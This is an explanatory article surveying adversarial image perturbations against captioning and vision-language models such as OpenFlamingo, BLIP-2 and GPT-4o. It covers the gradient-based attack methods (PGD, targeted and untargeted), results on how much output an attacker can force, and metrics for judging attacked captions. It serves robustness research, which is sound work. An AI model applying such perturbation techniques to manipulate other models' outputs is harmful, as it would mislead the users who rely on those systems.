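# Adversarial attacks on image captioning models and the fluency of the captions they produce

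## How a captioning model writes a sentence and what an attack changes

An image captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence about it. Some only write captions, while others are general vision-language models that also answer questions about images. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model write something different. Researchers first found such attacks on image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. A captioning model writes a sequence of words, so an attack can disturb the caption's language as well as its content.

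Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source captioning model. For one unaltered photograph, the model wrote "Banana for drink." After each pixel was changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, it wrote "A pug in an onion." With changes of up to 4/255 to the same photograph, it wrote "Armadillo is riding armadillo." For an attacked picture of giraffes, it repeated "spider web" over and over.

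All three captions are false, but they differ in fluency. "A pug in an onion" is a grammatical phrase with no verb, as is common in captions. "Armadillo is riding armadillo" drops its articles, as newspaper headlines do, but its subject, verb and object are in the right order. The scene is bizarre, but a reader can picture it. The repeated "spider web" is neither a sentence nor a phrase, although each pair of words is fine on its own.

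A caption can therefore be ungrammatical, meaningless or false, and none of these implies the others. "Two giraffe is standing in zoo" is ungrammatical, yet it is easy to understand and may be true. "The zoo sleeps inside its own Tuesday" is grammatical but meaningless. In what follows, a caption is fluent if it is grammatical and readable as a sentence (or as the kind of phrase that captions commonly use), and accurate if it is true of the image. The model wrote the clumsy phrase "Banana for drink" without any attack, so it is fairer to compare attacked captions with the model's captions for unattacked images than with textbook English.

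### From image to words

A captioning model has two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called image features. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common type of encoder that cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and computes one list for each square. The decoder then writes the caption one token at a time, choosing each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The vocabulary of an early and influential captioning model, described in *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), contained every word that appeared at least five times in the training captions.

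At each step the decoder computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The exponential of a number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every position, even where it makes no sense. A decoder writes grammatical captions because training has given high probabilities to tokens that continue a sentence properly, not because a separate component checks the grammar.

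The probability of a whole caption S for an image I is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the image and from the tokens before it:

P(S | I) = ∏ₜ P(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, I)

Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The table below follows one caption, "A man throwing a frisbee in a park", which the Show and Tell model wrote for a real photograph. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

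| Text so far | Next token | Probability | A rival token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0.90 | Two, 0.04 |
| A | man | 0.50 | boy, 0.15 |
| A man | throwing | 0.30 | holding, 0.25 |
| A man throwing | a | 0.90 | the, 0.04 |
| A man throwing a | frisbee | 0.80 | ball, 0.08 |
| A man throwing a frisbee | in | 0.50 | on, 0.12 |
| A man throwing a frisbee in | a | 0.70 | the, 0.20 |
| A man throwing a frisbee in a | park | 0.50 | field, 0.35 |
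| A man throwing a frisbee in a park | (end) | 0.90 | with, 0.03 |

Multiplying the nine probabilities gives about 0.015. Even a good caption has a small probability, because so many other captions would also do.

The image matters more for some words than for others. The decoder needs the image to tell whether the man is throwing a frisbee or a ball, but after "a frisbee in", it could guess "a" or "the" from English grammar alone. The decoder's language prior is what it expects from the preceding text, without the image. This prior can be enough to produce much of a text. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, trained their model partly on web pages with long paragraphs between the images, and suspected that it could produce most of the tokens in those paragraphs without using an image.

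### Choosing the tokens and stopping

The caption depends on both the probabilities and the method used to select tokens from them. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, as in the table. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Beam search extends several unfinished captions at each step and keeps only the best few.

Beam search can find a more probable caption than greedy decoding. Suppose "A man throwing" is initially more probable than "A man holding", so greedy decoding discards "A man holding". After "A man holding", the probability of "a" is 0.98, and that of "frisbee" after it is 0.95. "A man holding a frisbee" then has a probability of about 0.105, against 0.097 for "A man throwing a frisbee".

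Keeping more candidates does not always help. The original *Show and Tell* work used a beam of 20 captions. In a 2016 follow-up, also titled *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues tried several sizes and were surprised to get their best results with three. With the smaller beam, about 60% of the model's captions were word-for-word copies of training captions, compared with about 80% with the larger one. Much of the fluency of that model's ordinary output therefore came from the people who wrote the training captions.

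The decoder stops writing when it produces the end token, a special entry in the vocabulary that marks the caption as complete. At every step, the decoder gives this token a probability in the same way as any other. If it never chooses the end token, the caption continues until it reaches a length limit. Gao and colleagues set that limit at 20 tokens in their evaluation of OpenFlamingo and used beam search with a width of three.

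### Teacher forcing

During training, the decoder does not continue its own text. It receives a caption that a person wrote, and at each position it computes the probability of the next human token given the human tokens before it. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L(S, I) = −Σₜ log P(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, I)

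A low loss means the model gives the human caption a high probability. For the frisbee caption in the table, the loss is about 4.2.

When the trained model captions a new image, the decoder continues from its own earlier words instead of a human caption's, as it did in training. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the preceding text for every later token. Vinyals and colleagues treated this mismatch as a flaw in the training method. They gradually replaced some of the human words with the model's own during training, which brought its captions somewhat closer to human ones.

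Attackers also use teacher forcing. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the selected token the same, so the attacker can't tell from the token how to adjust the image. The probability of a given token in a given sentence, however, changes smoothly with the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, therefore fed the decoder the caption they wanted and measured how probable each word in it was. This attack works on the probability of each word after a prescribed text, but the caption a user sees depends on what the decoder actually wrote. If an attack changes the opening to "A pug", the probability of "park" after "A man throwing a frisbee in a" no longer directly affects the output.

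### Two designs

The evidence on attacked captions comes from two rather different kinds of model, and they differ most in where the decoder learned its English.

The older design has a small recurrent decoder trained only on captions. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. In Show and Tell, this memory held 512 numbers. The encoder was a network already trained to classify images, and its features entered the decoder once, before the first word. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) presented a variant that lets the decoder draw on different parts of the image for different words. Vinyals and colleagues, who built Show and Tell, also tried starting from word representations learned on a large collection of news text, but dropped the idea after finding no significant gain. Their decoder therefore learned English entirely from captions. Training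 captions usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with five captions written by people. Its 2014 training set had 82,783 images, or roughly 414,000 short and rather similar sentences.

The newer design starts with a large language model already trained on a very large body of text and gives it image features. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) traces this approach through Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model that linked an existing language model to an existing encoder. OpenFlamingo is an open reproduction of Flamingo. Its builders left the encoder and language model unchanged and added new layers between the language model's own to let each text token draw on the image features. The version that wrote the pug and armadillo captions has about 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about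 7 billion of them in the language model.

Another way to connect the parts is a projector, a small network that converts image features into the same form as the language model's tokens. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a 50-million-parameter projector to connect an encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model. The language model processes the converted features as if they were words at the start of the text. Most current vision-language models go further and train the encoder and language model together on images and text, so the language model's parameters change too.

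Lee and colleagues also measured how well their model performed when it had to rely on its language prior. On MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions about images, GLM-5.2 answered 42.3% correctly without the image and 56.8% with it, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. Exam questions contain far more helpful text than a request for a caption, so these figures probably overstate what the prior could do in captioning. They still suggest that a large language model can get a lot from its prior when the image features are useless.

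### What the attacker changes

In the attacks considered here, the attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the image I without changing the model, which then receives I + δ instead of I. The attacker computes δ for a purpose, and it can have effects that random changes of the same size cannot.

Two measures are commonly used for the size of the change an attack makes to an image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to many dimensions. If every value in a 224 by 224 color image, with three color values per pixel, changes by 1/255, the ℓ∞ size is about 0.004 and the ℓ2 size is about 1.5. If one black pixel in a grayscale image turns white,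 both sizes are exactly 1. The faint change across the whole picture is therefore larger by the ℓ2 measure than the white dot, although a viewer is more likely to notice the dot. Carlini and Wagner accept that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

The budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets each value change by at most 1, and a budget of 4/255 lets it change by at most 4. Some attacks have no fixed budget. Chen and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the attack's loss and the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation, and searched for a weight at which the attack succeeded with as little distortion as possible.

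To find a good perturbation, the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the loss. The gradient supplies this: for every value in the image, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value goes up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a method that takes one step, moving every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller version of the step many times. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, give the update in this form, where α is the step size:

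new image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient))

The clipping, called the "projection", moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can range from 116 to 124. If a step would take it to 125, the clipping returns it to 124. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step.

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, because the calculation runs backward from the loss through the decoder and the encoder to the pixels. An attack with access to the weights is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes two main options for a black-box attacker, who can either query the model repeatedly and learn from its answers or compute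 the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

The remaining choice is the attack's goal, which strongly affects the language of the resulting caption. A targeted attack tries to produce a caption, or particular words, that the attacker has chosen. When the target is a whole caption, the attacker lowers the loss of that caption. If the attack fully succeeds and the target caption is grammatical, the output is too.

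An untargeted attack only aims to move the model away from its correct or original caption. It usually does this by raising the loss of a correct caption, without specifying a replacement. In the frisbee example, pushing the probability of "frisbee" after "A man throwing a" from 0.8 down to 0.001 would raise the loss from about 4.2 to 10.9, even if the probabilities of the caption's other words stayed the same. The loss is equally high whichever tokens receive the lost probability. The caption stays fluent but becomes false if most of it goes to "ball", and becomes ungrammatical if most of it goes to "of". The pug, armadillo and spider web examples all came from untargeted attacks.

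## A fixed list of labels and an open set of sentences

An image classifier computes a score for each label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a standard list of 1,000 labels. An attack can make such a classifier label a dog as a toaster, but it cannot make the classifier return anything outside the list. The answer is therefore always well formed, however badly the attack has corrupted the calculation.

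At each step, a captioning model chooses a token from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. But the model has no list of permitted token sequences, so both "A man throwing a frisbee" and "A of throwing frisbee a" are possible outputs.

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, built a captioning system that works from a closed list. For a new image, it finds the 90 most similar training images, collects the captions that people wrote for them, and picks the one that overlaps most with the others. An attack could make this system pick a false caption, but the caption would still be one that a person had written. The system scored 26.0 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions, against 25.7 for a recurrent captioning model. Human judges rated 27.6% of its captions at least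 as good as a person's, against 29.0% for the recurrent model.

Vinyals and colleagues argued for models that write their own sentences, pointing out that as scenes become more complex, a stored sentence is less likely to fit a new image unless the number of stored sentences grows exponentially. A model that composes new sentences avoids this problem, but its output, unlike a stored sentence, is not guaranteed to be a sentence.

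### Counting the sequences

A simple count shows how much room there is for bad output. Suppose that the vocabulary has 10,000 words and that every caption is ten words long. The number of possible sequences is then 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰. Now assume, purely for illustration, that about ten words would be plausible at each step. That makes 10¹⁰ natural captions, which is a share of

10¹⁰ / 10⁴⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

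of all the sequences. For a classifier, the corresponding share is 1.

The figure of ten comes from an early essay, *Psycholinguistics*. It estimates that if you interrupt a speaker at random, about ten words on average could continue the sentence grammatically and meaningfully. Often only one word fits, and sometimes thousands do. The essay uses the estimate to argue that people cannot have memorized all the sentences they understand, since there would be at least 10²⁰ twenty-word sentences. A larger estimate would strengthen that argument, but it would make natural captions less rare.

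Measurements on real captions give a similar figure. Devlin and colleagues reported that three captioning models had perplexities between 13.2 and 18.1 on human captions. A model with a perplexity of 13 is about as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words. Using these perplexities in place of ten plausible words at each step gives between 1.6 × 10¹¹ and 3.8 × 10¹² natural captions, still less than one in 10²⁷ of all sequences. This is only a rough check, because perplexity is not a count of plausible words and it depends on the image. But even with 100 plausible words at each step, the share would be 10⁻²⁰.

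### Why rarity is not enough

Natural captions are a tiny fraction of the word sequences a decoder can produce. A decoder that drew its words at random would almost never write one, but real decoders do so all the time. An attack changes the image but not the vocabulary, so this fraction stays the same. The rarity of natural captions therefore explains why ungrammatical output is possible, but not why an attack would produce it.

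Captioning models ordinarily produce a tiny fraction of the captions they could produce. The recurrent model that Devlin and colleagues tested produced only about 6,700 different captions for 20,244 images. The training set already contained 60.3% of the model's captions, compared with 4.8% of the captions that people wrote for the same images.

A more useful measure is the probability q that the decoder picks a plausible next token when the text so far is plausible. If we assume for simplicity that q is the same at every step, a ten-word caption is plausible throughout with probability q¹⁰.

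| q, the chance of a plausible word at each step | Chance that all ten words are plausible |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (random choice) | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 |

The count above corresponds to the top row, where the decoder has completely lost its language prior. A much smaller loss can still damage the text. If q falls from 0.999 to 0.9, about two captions in three contain at least one implausible word. Longer descriptions are more likely to contain one. At a q of 0.99, only about 61% of 50-word texts have no implausible words.

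An attack can also make a caption false without lowering q, as when "ball" replaces "frisbee". Even without an attack, q is not exactly 1. For example, the recurrent model captioned an ordinary photograph "a bedroom with a bed and a bed".

In practice q varies from step to step, and one strange word can make the next more likely. Still, the formula separates the number of bad sequences from the decoder's tendency to produce them, whereas the count combines the two. Altering the image can change only the decoder's tendency.

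### "Continuous and closed"

In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) described an untargeted attack that produced two ungrammatical captions. They attributed this to the difference between the output spaces of captioning and classification. They wrote that the classification space is "continuous and closed", so an attacked prediction jumps from one label to another, whereas captioning has "massive non-meaningful captions around every meaningful caption".

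A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it still gives a well-formed answer when it is fooled. The retrieval system of Devlin and colleagues would do the same even though it outputs sentences, because it selects them from a fixed set of existing captions.

The term "continuous" is harder to defend, because continuity does not distinguish a classifier from a captioning model. In both, the image and the probabilities vary continuously, but the output is discrete and changes abruptly when a different label or caption scores highest.

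Xu and colleagues did not say which measure of distance between captions they meant by "around". For targeted attacks in the same work, they used a penalty that adds a fixed amount for every word that differs from the target. Counting differing words in this way gives their claim a definite meaning. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a ten-word caption has 99,990 neighbors that differ from it in exactly one word. If ten words, including the original, fit in each position, only 90 of these neighbors are natural, or less than 0.1%, so by this measure nonsense does surround sensible captions.

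For an attacker, however, the important distance is how far the decoder's scores must shift. In the frisbee example, the decoder gave "throwing" a probability of 0.30 and "holding" 0.25 after "A man". The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so an attack has to shift this difference by only ln(0.30/0.25), or about 0.18, to bring "holding" level with "throwing". The word "of" makes less sense at the same point. If its probability is one in a million, bringing it level takes a shift of about 12.6, which is 69 times as large, even though this change also replaces only one word.

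Untargeted attacks can produce readable captions, such as "A pug in an onion" and "Armadillo is riding armadillo". If the abundance of nonsense were the whole explanation, they would almost always produce nonsense. Readability depends on whether an attack raises the scores of tokens like "of" or only those of tokens like "holding", which the number of bad captions does not determine.

### Why captions are not classes

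Chen and colleagues gave two reasons why treating every caption as a label and reusing the methods for attacking classifiers does not work well. There would be an enormous number of classes, possibly more than the number of training images, and many of them would mean the same thing. For example, the Show and Tell model's three most probable captions for one photograph of a stop sign placed the sign on "the side of a road", "the corner of a street" and "the side of a street".

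An image can have many true captions, which affects what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label to a wrong one. If each caption were treated as a separate label, an attack that changed "road" to "street" would also count as a success, even though the caption would still be true. Researchers who attack captioning models therefore need another test, such as an exact match with a target sentence or a score for similarity to the original.

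Chen and colleagues also tested whether fooling the classifier is enough to fool the captioning model. Show and Tell used the image classifier Inception-v3 as its encoder. The researchers took 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly and chose a random wrong label as the target for each. They then attacked the classifier alone with two established methods, an iterative gradient attack and a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for a small perturbation. Both produced the target label for every image.

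The researchers then gave the same altered images to Show and Tell. They counted an attack as a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or from broader categories up to five levels above it in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. For the target "broccoli", the words "vegetable" and "food" also counted. Even so, the iterative attack succeeded on only 34.5% of the images, and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 22.4%.

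An attack that Chen and colleagues designed for captioning did much better than the classifier attacks, with smaller perturbations. When used to put one chosen word into the caption, it succeeded 97.1% of the time with an average ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.6, compared with 15.6 and 2.9 for the classifier attacks.

A likely reason is that the label and the caption depend on the image features in different ways. The classifier's last layer turns the features into 1,000 scores, and many different changes to the features can give the same label the highest score. The decoder applies its own weights to the features, so a change that produces the intended label may affect the caption differently. The classifier may also have differed from the captioning models' encoders. Chen and colleagues mentioned elsewhere that caption training had altered those encoders. If the classifier they attacked did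 not have these alterations, some perturbations would have failed because they were made for a slightly different network.

The results show that an attacker who can fully control an image's label can only partly control its caption. They don't measure how often the captions stayed correct, because an attack could miss its target word and still produce a false caption. They also don't measure how many captions were ungrammatical, since Chen and colleagues only looked for words.

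### How much text an input can dictate

Comparing captions to labels helps in working out how much control an attacker has, even though captions make poor labels for judging an attack. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the possible continuations of a given length. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a continuation of t tokens, there are Vᵗ classes, or about 10⁴⁷ for a typical vocabulary of 50,000 and a continuation of ten tokens.

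The models took only text. Fort left the words unchanged and added a perturbation directly to the activations, the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each input token. Many vision-language models insert image features into the language model at this same point, which makes the attack relevant to captioning. Fort chose a target continuation and computed its loss with teacher forcing. An optimizer adjusted the perturbation for up to 300 steps to lower this loss.

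The longest continuation that the attack could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens under attack:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128. An attacker who changed the activations of a single input token could therefore dictate about 128 output tokens.

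Fort also expressed the result in bits. If each token has d activations of p bits each, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit is

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 activations of 16 bits per token and a vocabulary of 50,304, which gives a χ of about 16. Fort summarizes the range as 16 to 25 bits. This fits the five Pythia models, whose measured values run from 15 to 25 even though their parameter counts differ by a factor of 40. Three other models Fort tested fall outside the range, two at 27 and 29 bits and Microsoft's Phi-1 at 49.

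These numbers suggest that an attacker has ample room to control a caption by changing the image. Choosing one of 10⁴⁰ captions takes about 133 bits, and controlling each of those bits takes 25 input bits, for a total of roughly 3,300. With a budget of 1/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image has three possible settings, which gives about 239,000 bits, some 70 times as many as needed. This extrapolation is generous because Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations and did not attack any images. It shows only that a shortage of adjustable values is unlikely to stop an attacker.

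Fort explains the pattern geometrically. A model divides the space of all inputs into regions, one for each output. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 regions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so Fort expects regions of all the different labels to lie close to a typical image. A small step in the right direction can then reach any label. When there are more classes than dimensions, the regions cannot all lie near each point, much as two hundred countries on a flat map cannot all meet at one border point, so a small step reaches only some of them. This argument is a heuristic and not a proof, since in three or more dimensions any number of regions can in principle all share borders.

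Captions belong to the crowded case, with 10⁴⁰ classes, so a small perturbation to a particular image should not be able to reach most of them. We can't infer from the geometry whether the captions it can reach are sentences. The repetitive output that Devlin and colleagues found suggests that a few thousand stock captions take up much of the space of ordinary photographs, in which case a nearby caption would probably be fluent. But an attacked image may have features unlike those of any ordinary photograph, and the caption regions in that part of the space could be quite different.

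### Random strings and real sentences

Fort's targets were strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, so nearly all of them were gibberish. The attack had to overcome the model's language prior at almost every token, and it succeeded. A good language prior therefore does not protect a model against an attacker who wants a particular piece of nonsense. But this result gives no reason to expect nonsense from attacks that don't aim for it.

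Another question is whether real sentences are easier to force than random text. Fort mentioned that first trials with natural text showed no big difference. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues later measured this in a similar setting in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They put one adjustable vector in front of a language model's input and optimized it until the model could reproduce a chosen text. The natural texts came from books, and the random ones were words drawn from a list of 100,000. The table gives the longest text each model could reproduce with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

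| Model | Natural text, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

For the Pythia models, which Fort mostly used, the difference is small. For the largest Llama model, a single vector could hold about twice as much natural text as random text. Kuratov and colleagues explain this by the uncertainty that the vector has to remove. A good language model can already guess many of the words in a real sentence, so the vector only has to supply the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from book text and about 4,500 from random words, which is nearly the same amount. (The Pythia models did not follow this rule as well, and their vectors removed more bits from random words.)

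A targeted attacker with limited control should therefore find it easier to force a sentence than gibberish of the same length, and the difference should be larger with a stronger language model. However, captions are much shorter than these texts, and a small image perturbation gives the attacker much less control than a freely chosen vector.

Kuratov and colleagues counted correct tokens under teacher forcing, which hides how an early mistake affects the rest of the text, a problem that classifiers do not have. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the models write freely from such vectors. In one test, three Llama models got about 99% of the tokens right under teacher forcing but less than 1% when they continued from their own output. The few errors under teacher forcing were almost all at the first or second token, and after a wrong start the models never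 got back to the target text. When Tarasov and colleagues required perfect reproduction and lengthened the text one token at a time, Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced about 1,438 tokens on average. A vector can therefore encode a long text, at least if the text is natural, but an attacker who wants a particular caption has to get the first words exactly right.

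## How fluency and accuracy are measured in attacked captions

Researchers who attack captioning models mostly score the results with standard captioning metrics, which compare a caption with human-written captions of the same image. Unattacked models rarely write badly broken sentences, so captioning researchers mainly care whether a caption fits the image. After an attack, a low score can mean that the caption is false, malformed or both.

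### Comparing a caption with other captions

For a targeted attack, the simplest test is whether the caption matches the target exactly. Xu and colleagues also gave partial credit for each target word that appeared at its intended position. This can be harsh. If the target is "A man throwing a frisbee in a park" and the model writes "A young man throwing a frisbee in a park", the extra word shifts all the later ones, so only one of the eight positions matches, although the caption is fluent and means almost the same. For attacks that aim at single words, Chen and colleagues used keyword matching, which checks the caption only for the chosen word.

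For BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, give this formula, which uses sequences of up to four words:

BLEU-4 = BP × exp(¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

Here pₙ is the share of the caption's n-word sequences that also occur in the human caption. BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 if the caption is longer than the human one and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the caption's length and r is the human caption's. BLEU-1 uses only single words, so word order does not affect it. BLEU-4 falls when the words are out of order, but also when a good sentence uses different words from the human caption.

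ROUGE-n is the share of the human caption's n-word sequences that the model reproduced. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both captions in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered. That makes it somewhat sensitive to word order, but only among words that match.

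CIDEr compares sequences of one to four words and gives rare ones more weight, so "frisbee" counts for much more than "a". It averages the similarities for the four lengths. If the words of a correct caption are scrambled, it loses most of the longer matches but keeps the single-word matches, so its CIDEr score can stay well above zero. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in captions, such as "man", "frisbee" and "man throwing frisbee". Anderson and colleagues, who introduced SPICE in 2016, assumed that captions are well formed and suggested adding a separate fluency measure where they might not be.

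### Comparing a caption with the image, or asking a judge

CLIPScore rates a caption without comparing it to human captions. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, to turn the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the score rises with the similarity between the lists. CLIP is often only weakly sensitive to word order, so a scrambled caption that names the right objects can still score well. Many captioning models, including OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's image encoder, so a perturbation that causes a captioning error may also distort CLIPScore and make the false caption look accurate. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the caption against the original image.

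A language model can also judge the captions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, used this method for targeted attacks on commercial models, which aimed to make the model describe a different, chosen image. They had the model caption both the attacked image and the chosen one, and a judge rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. They told the judge not to penalize differences in sentence structure, so a garbled caption about the right subject could still pass.

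Sun and colleagues counted any similarity score above 0.3 as a success, though their instructions to the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". On GPT-4o, their best version succeeded on 67.7% of images, with an average similarity of 0.28. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes would average only about 0.41, so many of them shared little more than a general theme with the target. A judge could also rate grammar, but only if instructed to.

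### Measuring fluency itself

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity under a separate language model that never receives the image. If q is that model's probability for each token and the caption S has N tokens, then

PPL(S) = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln q(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁))

A low value means that the language model assigned the text a high probability. This model is separate from the captioning model because the captioning model is under attack and may assign a high probability to its own broken text.

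Perplexity is an imperfect measure of grammaticality because it also rises when a caption describes an unlikely scene. "Armadillo is riding armadillo" would score badly partly for this reason, and an attack that produces grammatical captions of strange scenes raises perplexity too.

Repeated text has the opposite problem, because a language model soon picks up the pattern and gives each further repetition a high probability. Suppose it gives the first "spider" a probability of 0.0001 and the first "web" 0.2, the second "spider" 0.01 and the second "web" 0.8, and every later word 0.9. Eight repetitions of "spider web" then have a perplexity of about 2.9, and sixteen have about 1.8. The score improves as the caption repeats because the few improbable words at the start make up a smaller share of the text.

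An acceptability classifier is a model trained to tell well-formed sentences from malformed ones. A common training set, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, has roughly 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each marked as acceptable or not. Most are full sentences, so the classifier may reject normal captions that are only noun phrases, such as "A pug in an onion". If it rejected 30% of the captioning model's ordinary captions and 35% of its attacked ones, the attack would account for only five percentage points of the 35%.

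Human raters can judge fluency directly. In the THumB protocol for rating captions, they separately score precision (whether the caption is true of the image) and recall (whether it covers the important content of the image), then subtract points for poor fluency. Studies of attacked captions need this separation between accuracy and fluency, but human rating takes far more work than automatic scoring.

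### Four captions, three measures

A small example shows what these measures miss. The table scores four captions against the human caption "A man throwing a frisbee in a park". The perplexity scores assume a simple language model based only on pairs of neighboring words, which gives every ordinary pair a probability of 0.1 and every odd pair, such as "park man", a probability of 0.001. The first word is paired with the start of the caption.

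| Caption | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "A man tossing a frisbee in a park" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 10 |
| Fluent but false: "A cat on a sofa in a kitchen" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Scrambled: "In frisbee a tossing park man a a" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 562 |
| Repeated: "In a park in a park in a" | 0.63 | 0.50 | 10 |

BLEU-1 gives the true caption and its scrambled version the same score, and it scores the repetitive caption above the fluent but false one. ROUGE-L separates the true caption from the other three but gives those three the same score. Perplexity distinguishes only the scrambled caption from the rest. Separating the fluent but false caption from the repetitive one therefore requires a direct count of repeated text, even when ROUGE-L and perplexity are used together. For example, all seven word pairs in the cat caption are different, while the repetitive caption has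 only three distinct pairs among its seven.

A moderate fall in ROUGE-L is weak evidence that a caption has kept its structure, because common words such as "a" and "in" can keep the score up by themselves. In the table, ROUGE-L falls by 43% from the true caption to any of the other three, including the scrambled one. *VEAttack* (2025), a paper on attacks that target only the encoder, reports a fall of 45.8% when its attack was used on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, and interprets this moderate decline as a sign that the captions kept some structural coherence.

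BLEU-1 has the same weakness in real data. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked BLIP-2, a captioning model built around a language model. One version of their attack cut CIDEr by 94% but BLEU-1 by only about 47%, from 0.76 to 0.40.

### How low can a fluent caption score?

To see what a bad CIDEr score looks like, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions from COCO among the images and scored them. Over 100 shuffles, the average score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. By comparison, OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on unattacked images. Human captions are about as fluent as captions get, so fluent captions can score close to zero if they are paired with the wrong images.

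With a budget of 4/255, their untargeted attack brought the score down to 1.69, below the shuffled captions. Either broken grammar or a change of subject could explain this. COCO captions describe everyday scenes in a similar style, so even a caption for the wrong image often shares phrases like "a man" or "on a table" with the right ones. With a smaller budget, the same attack made OpenFlamingo caption a photograph of a plane "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl". That caption is fluent but has almost no words in common with a typical COCO caption, and a whole set of captions like it could also score below 3. The gap between the attacked and shuffled captions is also small, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

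A CIDEr score near zero means that the captions share few informative words with the human-written ones. Fluent but false captions and nonsensical ones can both score this low.

### What counts as a successful attack

Even for targeted attacks, definitions of success differ. Xu and colleagues required every specified word to appear at its exact position. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success whenever the output contained the complete target, whatever else it contained. They also cut the output to the target's length and computed BLEU-4 between the two. Nonsense after the target would affect neither measure. They avoided CIDEr for targeted attacks because it gives very little weight to common words, and the target's words become common when every image has the same target.

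Successful untargeted attacks are harder to count, since a changed caption may still be true. Xu and colleagues wrote that "it makes no sense to calculate how many captions are fooled" by such attacks, because there are many nonsensical captions close to every meaningful one.

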